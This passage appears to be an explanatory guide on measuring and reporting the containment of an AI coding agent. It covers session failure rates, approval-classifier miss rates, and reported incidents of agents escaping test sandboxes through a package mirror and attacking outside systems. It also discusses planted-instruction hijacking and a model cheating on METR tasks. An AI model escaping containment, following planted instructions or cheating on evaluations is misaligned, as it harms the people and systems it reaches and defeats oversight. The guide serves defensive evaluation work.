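For its own tests, the team should count only occasions when the failure could have occurred. To measure how often the agent deletes somebody else's branch, for example, it should divide the number of sessions with such a deletion by the number in which the agent worked on branches and could have deleted one. Dividing by all sessions would make the agent look safer whenever developers gave it more documentation to write.

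### Risk over many sessions

A small chance of failure in one session can become a large one over a few months. If each of N sessions fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of failures is N × p. These are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and treat the two quantities as equal. The expected number is indeed one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have several and others none. The two are nearly equal only when N × p is well below 1.

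Suppose the team's agent works through 300 sessions a week and proposes a dangerous overeager action in one session out of 200. The second figure is invented, and the team would have to measure its own. If the classifier misses 17.3% of these actions, the chance that one gets through in a given session is 0.5% × 17.3%, or about 0.087%. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval:

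| Classifier's miss rate | At least one in a week | At least one in 12 weeks | Expected number in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 13% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 17.3% | 23% | 96% | 3.1 |
| 29.7% | 36% | Over 99% | 5.3 |

In every row, the security department should expect the classifier to miss something within a few months, so the token's permissions and the backups have to limit the damage. Uncertainty about how often the agent proposes such actions matters more here than uncertainty about the miss rate. If the agent proposed them in one session out of 2,000, the 12-week figure in the middle row would fall to about 27%.

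The choice between 72 and 720 trials has a larger effect. If the agent meets one planted instruction a week for a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 19% under the 0.4% bound and up to 89% under the 4% bound. These are upper limits, not predictions. After n attempts with no failures, the chance of at least one failure in the next n could still be as high as 95%. To vouch for a year of use, a team would need to test many more attempts than the agent will face in that year.

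All of this assumes that failures are independent, and the formula can be badly wrong when they aren't. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025) tested an agent running on a 2024 Claude model with five harmful tasks that a planted instruction might give it. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured average was 80%. Attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others, and repeating an attempt doesn't help much if the agent nearly always refuses that task.

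When rates differ between situations in this way, the formula overstates the overall chance of at least one failure, but people in situations with high failure rates face a greater chance than it gives. A classifier with an average miss rate of 17% might catch nearly every dangerous action after a precise request but miss most of them after a vague one, so developers who write vague requests would see failures much more often than their colleagues.

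A shared cause can also make many sessions fail together. If somebody publishes a flaw in the package mirror, or the provider replaces the model behind the classifier, the risk changes for every session at once, and months of clean sessions may no longer be relevant. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same three days used the same mirror and could read one another's messages. It would have been practically impossible for them all to choose that target independently in that time.

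The same problem arises when a team multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards. In Anthropic's study with professional testers, the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 of the missed commands. Some commands apparently looked harmless enough to get past both safeguards, so a second safeguard adds less protection than its own miss rate suggests. The team should test its safeguards together as well as separately.

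### Attackers who adapt

The calculations so far treat the attacks as given, but an attacker can choose them. A fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on the success of an attacker who adapts. A capable attacker can use the best attack in the set, or study the agent and write a better one, which may succeed far more often. In 2025, CAISI reported that attacks developed for the model under test succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

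For Trajectory Labs' test, this lower bound is zero, which was already known before the test. The upper bounds of 0.4% and 4% apply to an attacker who reuses attacks like those 72, and many real attackers do reuse what has worked elsewhere. But they don't apply to an attacker who installs the same version of Claude Code and spends a week experimenting with it. More runs of the same attacks wouldn't change that, because they would only make the estimate for those attacks more precise.

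A success rate per attempt has no natural denominator when the attacker adapts, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Effort is a better measure. The team can give a skilled tester access to a copy of its container, knowledge of the rules and a fixed number of days, then record how many attempts the tester needed for the first success. If the tester never succeeds, the report should give the days, the attempts and the tester's knowledge, but no percentage, and should treat the failure as a single result regardless of the number of attempts.

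The same goes for a model that is trying to get out, since it can learn from a blocked attempt. A measured rate is a better guide to overeager actions and honest mistakes in a team's ordinary sessions, because these don't usually involve anybody searching for a weakness. The rate is still an imperfect guide, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways around it within one session.

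### Failures that nobody tested for

A count covers only the kinds of failure that the test could have produced. Marchand and colleagues excluded escapes through the hypervisor, attacks that exploit physical properties of the hardware, and attempts to talk an operator into helping, so their success rates, however precise, give no information about those routes.

Developers don't always know what their tests leave out. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It thinks other gaps probably remain. At OpenAI, a thousand blocked attempts to connect directly to the internet would have put an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of such attempts, but the agents would still have got out through the mirror.

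The team should give each class its own row, with the number of attempts beside it, including classes with zero attempts. A class with no attempts has an upper bound of 100%, even if the team has tested other classes many times, and one clean attempt lowers that bound only to 95%. An overall safety score that averages the tested classes would treat the untested ones as if they behaved the same way, and there is usually no reason to believe this. Some classes are missing because they are hard to test, and a failure that is hard to test for may also be hard to notice in use.

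## Telling an overclaim from a calibrated report

The team can't test everything itself, so its report to the security department will have to rely partly on what Anthropic writes about the classifier, what researchers publish about containers and what vendors promise about sandboxes. A claim is calibrated if it is as strong as its evidence and states its conditions and uncertainty. An overclaim is stronger or broader than the evidence offered for it. The two can be hard to tell apart even when everybody is honest, because some security claims are impossible to check.

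### Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a later attack may still break it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) works out the consequences of this asymmetry and mentions that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove that the password is safe, but no number of years without incident could refute the claim that a thief will eventually guess it.

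If a secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes from now on, nobody can observe that a system is secure, because that would require observing the future. One break-in at a system with measure X would refute the claim that X is sufficient for security. But no observation can refute the claim that X is necessary, because that would require identifying a secure system without X. So when an expert with good evidence that X stops an attack adds that X is necessary, no evidence can contradict the added claim.

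| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| This sandbox is enough to contain the agent | One escape | Yes |
| Without this sandbox, the agent is not contained | An agent that never does harm without it | No |
| Without this sandbox, the agent will do harm within 12 weeks | Twelve weeks without harm | Yes, if somebody would notice the harm |

The last claim is testable because it has a time limit. Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, which is doubtful for AI agents. Anthropic's models broke into companies' systems, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

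Security measures accumulate because evidence can support adding one but can never support removing it. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, a user would have to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. He thinks the waste matters most for measures that require repeated effort from people. Approval prompts are one such measure.

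A claim that X improves security can be refuted only if its author states the conditions under which X should make a visible difference. Suppose people who use X fare no better than people who don't. Someone who believes in X can reply that it is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data, and any of these may be true. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a reader objected that security is a spectrum, so nobody has to call anything simply secure. Herley's paper addresses this objection because it also covers claims that something improves security.

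### Security as a science, and the replies

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot argue that security researchers often leave their assumptions unstated and try to confirm them when they should try to refute them. For example, experts in the late 1970s assumed that people who had to include digits and special characters would choose random-looking passwords. Hardly anyone checked this assumption for three decades, and it turned out to be false. Herley and van Oorschot also warn that a mathematical proof of security applies to a model of the system, and only observation can show whether the real system matches the model.

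One suggestion is that authors answer a question posed by the scientist John Platt, who asked what experiment would disprove their hypothesis. This is hard to enforce. One workshop spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses, with almost no effect, because insisting would have left it without papers.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that this reliance on falsification is out of date. A single observation can refute a precise logical statement, but biologists and sociologists mostly explain how things happen, and their explanations are rarely statements of that kind. Spring and colleagues care more about whether researchers designed their observations well and whether the evidence justifies the generalisation. They count case studies and knowledge of mechanisms as evidence alongside experiments. They still endorse many of Herley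 and van Oorschot's recommendations.

Containment tests support part of this reply. SandboxEscapeBench reports four escape routes that its developers had not intended, and an escape by such a route may refute a claim about the test machine but not one about the container. The case for virtual machines also rests mainly on knowledge of their design. Still, asking what would refute a claim is a quick way to find out whether it is too vague to test.

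Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that a good benchmark result does not show that a safeguard works in general or permanently. Even a proof can miss a way to attack a system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show that the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keep information confidential. About four years later, the Spectre flaw showed that an attacker could infer secrets from tiny timing differences, which the proof did not cover. Böhme recommends searching for a way to defeat a safeguard, repairing both the system and the method that missed the problem, and then starting again.

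Böhme also says we must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. By Herley's argument, no observation could refute this, so it is better treated as a sensible working rule than as a finding.

### Six questions for any claim

A reader can put the following questions to any claim about containment, whether reassuring or alarming:

1. What exactly did the testers test? A result for a simulated copy or an older version may not hold for the product.
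2. Which attackers or tasks did they test it against? A safeguard that stops yesterday's attacks may not stop an attacker who studies it.
3. What did they compare it with? "Safer" has no meaning until the reader knows the alternative.
4. Who paid for the test, and who ran it? Whoever pays can often choose the question and decide whether to publish the answer.
5. What did they leave out? Common omissions are failures, blocked harmless actions and the number of attempts.
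6. What result would have changed their conclusion? If no result could have, the test doesn't support the conclusion.

### Anthropic's posts of March and August 2026

Anthropic explained in March 2026 how the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works, and announced in August that auto mode would become the default. The two posts describe the same safeguard but differ a lot in what they disclose.

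| | March | August |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No approval at all, and careful manual approval | A typical user's manual approval |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of real overeager actions, 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out | 11% in the tester study, 7% in Apollo Research's tests |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | No rate |
| Who ran the tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, a research vendor it hired, and outside testers |
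| Examples of the classifier at work | Misses, with their usual cause | Three dangerous actions that it stopped |

The March post is a good example of calibrated reporting. Anthropic singled out its worst result for the full system as "the honest number", gave the size of the small sample behind it and explained why the misses happened. It also said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approval altogether, but "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. Anthropic did not say what miss rate would have led it to hold the feature back.

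The August post contains more outside evidence. Apollo and Trajectory Labs both used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic disclosed that it had paid the professional testers and commissioned Trajectory Labs' evaluation, and it listed several limits of that evaluation.

The summary is broader than this evidence. Anthropic writes: "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review." The measures it lists include internal and outside red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), prompt-injection tests, the study with 1,053 testers and an analysis of real sessions. But Anthropic gives figures for manual review only for the tester study and the real sessions. Neither Apollo nor Trajectory Labs measured how a person approving actions would have done.

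The August post doesn't repeat the 17% miss rate. It does contain another 17%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused early in a session, and a hasty reader could easily confuse the two. The August results don't contradict what Anthropic conceded in March, because a classifier can be better than a typical user and worse than a careful one. But Anthropic changed the comparison, and someone who reads only the later post might not notice.

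Two other figures in the August post are weaker evidence than they seem. Business-plan customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been busier teams to begin with. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, which the post calls "evidence it's doing real work". A classifier that often blocks harmless commands could produce the same percentage.

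### Perfect scores in developers' own tests

Rashidi describes two systems with perfect reported results. The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Its developers report that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. The other, a transactional sandbox, groups an agent's actions into units that it can undo as a whole. Its developers report that it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and that every rollback succeeded.

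The 74.6% makes the first result more informative because it shows that the attacks usually worked before the strict policy applied, and blocking attacks that would fail anyway is little evidence that a safeguard works. The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because correct software will always produce a zero if the policy forbids the action an attack needs and the program applies the policy without exception. Such a test can reveal programming errors, but it can't show whether another team's policy would cover the next attack. Chen and Lin found many gaps in real denylists, which suggests that failures would come from incomplete policies.

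The Passport paper also states that its result assumes an intact enforcement program. For a coding agent, the team would have to check whether the agent can change any file the program depends on.

To judge the transactional sandbox result, a reader needs to know who decided which commands were high-risk. If the developers used the same definition to build the filter and to choose the test commands, the result was almost guaranteed. The reader also needs to know how many attempts there were and how much ordinary work the system blocks.

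### "Properly configured" sandboxes

Suppose a guide for developers states that no attempt has beaten a properly hardened environment. If nobody has defined "properly hardened" beforehand, anyone can say after an escape that the environment was not properly hardened, so no escape can disprove the statement. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate this kind of reasoning with the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge.

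The reader should also ask how many attempts there were. SandboxEscapeBench, with a planted weakness in every container, could not support such a statement.

The chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for coding agents, similarly claims in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the attack on Hugging Face "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". But the executive then takes a testable definition from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme from March 2026 that is still under review. The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as files, network and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for a sandbox in which the protected resource doesn't exist.

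The executive tries to score OpenAI's test environment, but most of the necessary information is missing. OpenAI's public account did not cover resource limits or file access, and it described the isolation only as "highly isolated". The executive concedes that public disclosures mostly do not allow a score. But without a score, nobody can say how far this sandbox was from a proper one, or what a proper one would have changed.

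The scheme also needs testing. It considers a sandbox protected against data theft if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The executive gives OpenAI's network layer a 2, yet the agents got out through that layer. Most of the scheme's scores for 26 existing products come from documentation, not tests.

A narrower version of the claim would be that the agents could not have reached the internet through the package mirror if the mirror had had no outbound connection. This version covers only one setting and one outcome, so a team could test it in an afternoon.

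### Alarming claims

Herley's asymmetry makes alarming claims easier to defend than reassuring ones. Nobody can disprove the claim that AI agents will break out of any container, because a breakout could always happen later.

Some good advice takes the same form. The official recommendation to use at least a hypervisor implies that a container alone is not enough, and a year without escapes from the team's container would not refute that. The advice is still reasonable, because the danger of a shared kernel is well understood and most of the work of adding a microVM comes at the start. But the team should present it as a design judgement, not a measured result.

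The word "escape" in news reports needs checking against the first question. Readers who see the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all called escapes may conclude that all three needed a stronger sandbox, but in two of them the testers could have prevented access by closing a connection.

Journalists don't always err on the side of alarm, as Help Net Security's slightly too reassuring account of SandboxEscapeBench shows.

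Researchers can overstate danger too. In the survey's abstract, Rashidi cites failure rates of 69% to 98% for denylists and out-of-scope action rates of up to 17.1% "under realistic prompting", but doesn't mention that a single gap counts as a failure or that the 17.1% figure comes from a small pilot. Rashidi calls the surveyed papers verified, but the check consisted of reading each paper's abstract page. Such a check can catch a wrong title or an invented finding, but not a condition that the paper's abstract leaves out.

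When a paper demonstrates an attack, Herley and van Oorschot's useful test is to ask what belief the attack disproves. Breaking a system that experts already considered weak teaches them much less than breaking one they trusted, and it doesn't show who needs a stronger defence or under what circumstances.

### When a vendor's data are the best available

A vendor's stake in a result is a reason to check its claims, but not to ignore its data, which for some questions is the only data available. Only Anthropic can see how often Claude Code users approve prompts, or which actions its employees refused. The 52 overeager actions come from real work, while outside researchers have had to invent their test cases.

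Vendor data are most convincing when they count against the vendor, as the 17% miss rate does, and least convincing when the vendor withholds a number readers need. For example, the comparison of flagged sessions means little without the share of sessions Anthropic's monitoring flagged in each mode.

Vendors can also produce evidence that gives people a reason to drop a safeguard, which is the kind Herley found missing. In the tester study, a human check added almost nothing to the classifier. That is a reason not to ask people to approve routine commands a second time, at least if they pay as little attention as those testers did.

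### Incentives

Vendors earn more if customers feel safe enough to let agents run for longer. Anthropic writes that auto mode makes its models more practical for tasks that take hours, and longer tasks presumably also increase paid use. Customers can't easily question such claims. Venture in Security, an industry newsletter, says buyers of security products lack information and can't even tell whether more findings from a tool are good or bad. Gusto's 10% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

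AI laboratories want to look careful, but they may also benefit if their models look powerful, so even a frightening incident report can be good publicity. Outside testers often depend on the laboratories for access and sometimes for payment. Readers should therefore check who could edit a report before publication. Wijk and colleagues, for example, disclosed what OpenAI was allowed to remove from the report on their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

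Academic researchers need publishable results, and a paper is easier to publish if its defence gets a perfect score or its attack has a high success rate. The same people often build a defence and the benchmark that tests it, as Wu, Chen and colleagues did with Caper. Journalists work under time pressure, and a story about an escaped AI makes a better headline than one about a tester who forgot to close a connection.

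These incentives suggest what to look for first: the comparison and the failures when the source is a vendor, who chose the test cases when it is a researcher, and the original document when it is a news report. They don't show that any particular claim is false.

The team has its own incentive to report good results, because its developers like working without interruptions and could lose automatic approval after a bad report. It can guard against this by letting the security department choose some of the test cases. It should also write down, before the tests begin, which result would make it turn automatic approval off.

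## Writing a containment finding with its uncertainty

Suppose the team's first draft for the security department includes the sentence "Our sandbox prevents the agent from escaping." No test could establish that, and it leaves out everything the department needs to judge it. The team can write a better finding in six steps:

1. State the finding first, with the five parts of a containment claim.
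2. Give the count and its interval, not only a percentage.
3. Say how likely the outcome is and, separately, how good the evidence is.
4. List what nobody has tested.
5. Date the finding and set a day for reviewing it.
6. Say what result or event would change it.

The finding comes first because some readers will stop there. The third step is probably the least familiar to software teams, but intelligence analysts and climate scientists have written rules for it.

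### Likelihood and confidence

An agent that escapes in none of 5 attempts has the same measured escape rate as one that escapes in none of 500, but the second result deserves more trust. Likelihood is the probability that something happens, while confidence is how well the evidence supports a judgement about it. An interval around the escape rate reflects the number of attempts, but not whether the test resembled real use.

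ICD 203, the directive on analysis for US intelligence agencies, prescribes seven probability terms in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own seven. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define them as follows:

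| ICD 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

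The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A 60% chance is "likely" on the scale intelligence analysts use but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, so a writer who borrows these words has to name the scale.

ICD 203's main rule about confidence is that a confidence level and a likelihood must not appear in the same sentence. According to National Intelligence University (2024), the rule didn't end the confusion because the directive never defined the confidence levels, agencies used different criteria for them, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The university also points out that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but not almost certain with low confidence. Likewise, a team that has hardly tested for an escape should give a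 wider range or no probability, rather than report "almost no chance" of one.

The IPCC's method is more explicit. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, and describe the evidence so that readers can follow the judgement. Even so, Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

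### How readers understand probability words

Defining probability words in a table does little to align readers' interpretations. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the average overlap to 39%, and fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Putting the numbers in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%.

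Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalised precise readers. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. They recalculated the results without this penalty and got 51% for words alone and 82% with numbers in brackets. The brackets still have an advantage, though this was a recalculation of existing results rather than a second experiment.

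Participants' best estimates varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). This is a problem for reporting containment findings, which are mostly that something bad is unlikely. "Rare" can mislead too. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took it to mean a 10% risk on average, which would be disastrous as the share of sessions in which an agent leaked code.

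Some professionals avoid numbers because they suggest more precision than a judgement has. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words for eight years. Its members resisted at first but got used to it, and readers could see more clearly how uncertain the judgements were. The account comes from the person who promoted the practice, so it mainly shows that an organisation can adopt it.

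### What carries over to security

The team should put a number beside any probability word it uses, but even then these words are too coarse for failure rates per session. Rates of 0.9% and 0.01% are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Over a week with 300 independent sessions, the chance of at least one failure is 93% at the first rate and 3% at the second. Probability words work better for the chance of an event over a whole period, such as a leak in the next 12 weeks.

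Several of the IPCC's other rules fit containment well:

- **Conditional findings.** Authors should consider judging a cause and its effect separately. For an escape, the team would judge separately whether the agent tries and whether it succeeds.
- **Lack of knowledge.** "About as likely as not" means a probability of 33–66%, and authors may not use it to say that they don't know. For an attack that nobody has tested, the team should write "not tested".
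- **Framing.** People react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, so authors should consider giving both. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions also catches 83%.
- **Group judgement.** Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Team members can write down their own estimates before they discuss them.

The IPCC's criterion of agreement is harder to apply here because the IPCC often has many independent studies to compare, while the team may have one test of its own and a vendor's figures. If several colleagues agree about the same test, their agreement doesn't count as several pieces of evidence.

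Writers can also be too cautious. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the IPCC lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. The team can write "the container holds a repository token" without qualification.

### Official guidance on AI evaluations

As of October 2026, no official template appears to exist for reporting a containment test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the last of the draft's three stages covers analysing and reporting results. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, including from procurement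 specialists and others who use evaluation reports.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, misjudge uncertainty or confuse different notions of performance. Readers of SandboxEscapeBench could make the last mistake by treating the share of tasks solved at least once as the success rate per attempt.

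A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial testing of safeguards and evaluations of agents, all of which a containment report needs. For agents, the document refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and an example protocol from the evaluator METR. The team can use such guidance to run its tests but will have to design the report itself.

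### Results that depend on scoring, and results that change

In June, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several informative long tasks then had no data.

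METR published all three values and said it considered none of them robust. If it had published only the first, readers might have thought the range of 5 to 40 hours covered all the uncertainty, even though the choice of scoring alone changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Crashes create the same problem in an escape test. Excluding them would raise Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on SandboxEscapeBench from 84% to 100%.

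Marchand and colleagues set a good example for revising a result. In a note on the first page of their revised paper, they name the added models, report that one saturates the benchmark, and direct readers to a new section. They mark the changes in orange and keep the old results for comparison. They also explain that counting crashes as failures is not a change in scoring, so readers don't have to wonder whether the higher rates come from a new method.

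The revision's colour coding disappears when somebody copies the text. The original results section also still reports no success on the two hardest levels, without noting there that newer models have succeeded on them. The team could avoid both problems with a dated list of changes and a short note beside each outdated result.

### Statements after an incident

After an incident, people need information before the investigation is complete. Suppose the repository host's log shows that somebody used the agent's token from an unknown address. The team could send this to the security department and its developers the same day:

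> We have **confirmed** that somebody used the agent's repository token from an address outside our network at 14:10 on Tuesday. We cancelled the token at 14:50 and stopped all agent sessions. Our **provisional** finding, based on the host's log, is that there were downloads from one repository and no changes. We have not yet checked the package mirror's log. We **do not know** how the token left the container, or whether the agent, a package or a person sent it. We ask that nobody merge any of the agent's branches until we have reviewed them. We will send the next update by 17:00 on Wednesday.

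The statement gives times and actions but no cause, because early explanations are likely to need correcting. Anthropic, for example, later withdrew part of its account of why its models had attacked real companies.

Early counts also change, as Anthropic's did, so a team that writes "we found no other incidents" should say which records it searched, for what period and how closely. It should not write "no evidence of data loss" if nobody has looked for any yet.

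When new facts arrive, the team should distinguish an update from a correction. If the mirror's log later shows a second download, the team updates the provisional part. If the token was still valid at 15:30, the first statement was wrong, and the team should say so at the top of the next statement. As ICD 203 requires for changed judgements, the team should explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. It should send the correction to everyone who received the original statement, and keep the original available with a note attached.

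It helps to agree on this procedure beforehand. The IPCC's standing procedures include a protocol for possible errors in published reports (IPCC, 2018).

### What to publish and what to withhold

A detailed report lets others check a finding and learn from it, but it can also help an attacker. Marchand and colleagues released all 18 tasks of their benchmark. They argue that the release creates no new means of attack because every task uses a weakness that was already public. That reasoning is sound for disclosed flaws that have a fix, but it wouldn't apply to a weakness that a team has just found in its own server.

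If a weakness is still open, the team can withhold its exact location and the steps to exploit it, but report its class, how often the agent exploited it, its probable cause and when the team expects to fix it. The team should also say that it has withheld details and who may see them. The security department should get the full record, because it can't judge a finding without reading the evidence. Once the weakness is fixed, the team has much less reason to keep the details from other teams.

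If test cases are public, developers may train later models on text that includes them, and a high score may then partly reflect memory. This concern is realistic because, in one of the unintended escapes from SandboxEscapeBench, a model used details of a default login that it had memorised from public material. Marchand and colleagues therefore also keep a private test set. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has taken a similar approach with a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, although it initially covers models that interpret images.

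Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes or tell whether its owner reported only the good results. An independent reviewer can reduce these problems. The owner can also publish the number and classes of the tests in advance, along with a digest of the files, which would later show whether anyone had altered them. The team in the example has a more practical reason to keep its test cases private, since the agent can read any that are stored in the repository.

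### Rewriting "our sandbox prevents the agent from escaping"

Suppose the team has now run an escape test on a copy of its container. All the results below are invented. The executive gets one sentence:

> In September 2026, we told our coding agent 60 times to break out of its container. It never got out, but it crashed the test server twice, and it could still damage or leak our code from inside the container.

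The engineer gets a paragraph:

> On 14–18 September 2026, we tested a copy of the production container (image 4.2, shared kernel with all patches to 10 September) inside a separate virtual machine. We gave the production model a command line, told it to read a file on the host, and allowed it 10 million tokens per attempt. Each attempt started from a fresh copy. The agent read the file in 0 of 60 attempts, so we estimate its success rate under these conditions at below 4.9% (one-sided 95% bound). Leaving out the two attempts in which the host stopped responding raises the bound to 5.0%. We count those two crashes as containment failures of another kind (3.3%, 95% interval 0.9% to 11.4%). The evidence is limited because we ran the test once, on our own system, and nobody has repeated it. We give no probability of an escape in daily use because we have not measured how often the agent would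 try. We will repeat the test after any change to the model, kernel or image, and by 15 December at the latest. We would withdraw this finding after a single escape or the publication of a new kernel flaw that we have not patched.

The limitations note goes directly below it:

> We did not try to escape through the package mirror, misuse the repository token or redirect the agent with planted instructions. We also did not test larger token budgets, a human attacker who helps the agent, or unpublished flaws. The approval classifier was off, so the result does not cover it. We assume that the copy matches the production container. If it does not, the result may not apply. The security department holds the full logs, which we have not circulated because the cause of the crashes is not yet fixed.

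Each part of the original sentence needed a change:

| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our sandbox" | A particular container image on a patched, shared kernel | "Sandbox" could include the proxy and the mirror, which the test did not cover |
| "prevents" | 0 of 60 attempts, with an upper bound | No number of failed attempts can show that an escape is impossible |
| "the agent" | The production model with stated instructions, tools and tokens | Another model or a larger budget might succeed |
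| "escaping" | Reading a file on the host, with crashes counted separately | A crash on the shared server would harm other users even if the agent stayed inside |

The executive's sentence includes the crashes because they might affect an executive's decision, and leaves out the interval and the token limit because they would not. Its last clause is there because an executive could easily take "it never got out" to mean "it can't do any harm". The engineer's paragraph gives the crash result separately, as METR did with its different scorings, so that a reader who disagrees with the team's definition of failure can recalculate the rate.

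The team could have written that an escape in daily use is "very unlikely", and that claim might well be right. But to support it, the team would need records of ordinary sessions that show how often the agent probes its container without being told to.

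## Keeping a list of open questions and the evidence that would settle them

The team does not yet know how often its agent probes the container without being told to. It can mention this among the limitations in a September report, but people will probably forget it there. In a separate list of open questions, the team assigns someone to look for the answer and records what it will do once it has one.

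### What an entry contains

Each entry has five fields: the question, the best evidence so far with its date, the observation that would change the answer, where that observation would appear, and the decision that depends on the answer. "Does the agent try to reach unlisted addresses during ordinary work?" belongs on the list because an attempt would appear in the proxy's log. The list excludes "Is the sandbox secure?" because, as Herley argues, no observation could show that it is.

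Each entry should name the version tested and give the date of the test, which can be months before publication. For instance, a miss rate for Claude Code's classifier from March 2026 applies to an earlier model.

Before running a test, the team should write down what result would settle the question, preferably as a number. Suppose it can accept a classifier that misses up to 20% of dangerous actions, and it tests the classifier on 100 of them. If the classifier misses 12 or fewer, the whole 95% Wilson interval lies below 20% and the team keeps automatic approval. If it misses 28 or more, the whole interval lies above 20% and the team turns automatic approval off. With 13 to 27 misses, the question stays open, so the team has to test more actions and decide how to work in the meantime.

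Each entry should name the particular log, test or publication where the evidence would appear, and a person who checks it. The team can delete a question if no possible answer would change a decision. It should keep answered questions, because a new model or container image can reopen them.

### Five gaps in the research

The literature can supply questions for the list. Rashidi's survey of July 2026, a single-author preprint, sorts 39 papers on execution security, the boundary between an agent's decisions and the machine it runs on, into 17 categories. Thirty-one of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, and eight categories contain only one paper. Rashidi identifies five gaps between the categories and proposes a study for each.

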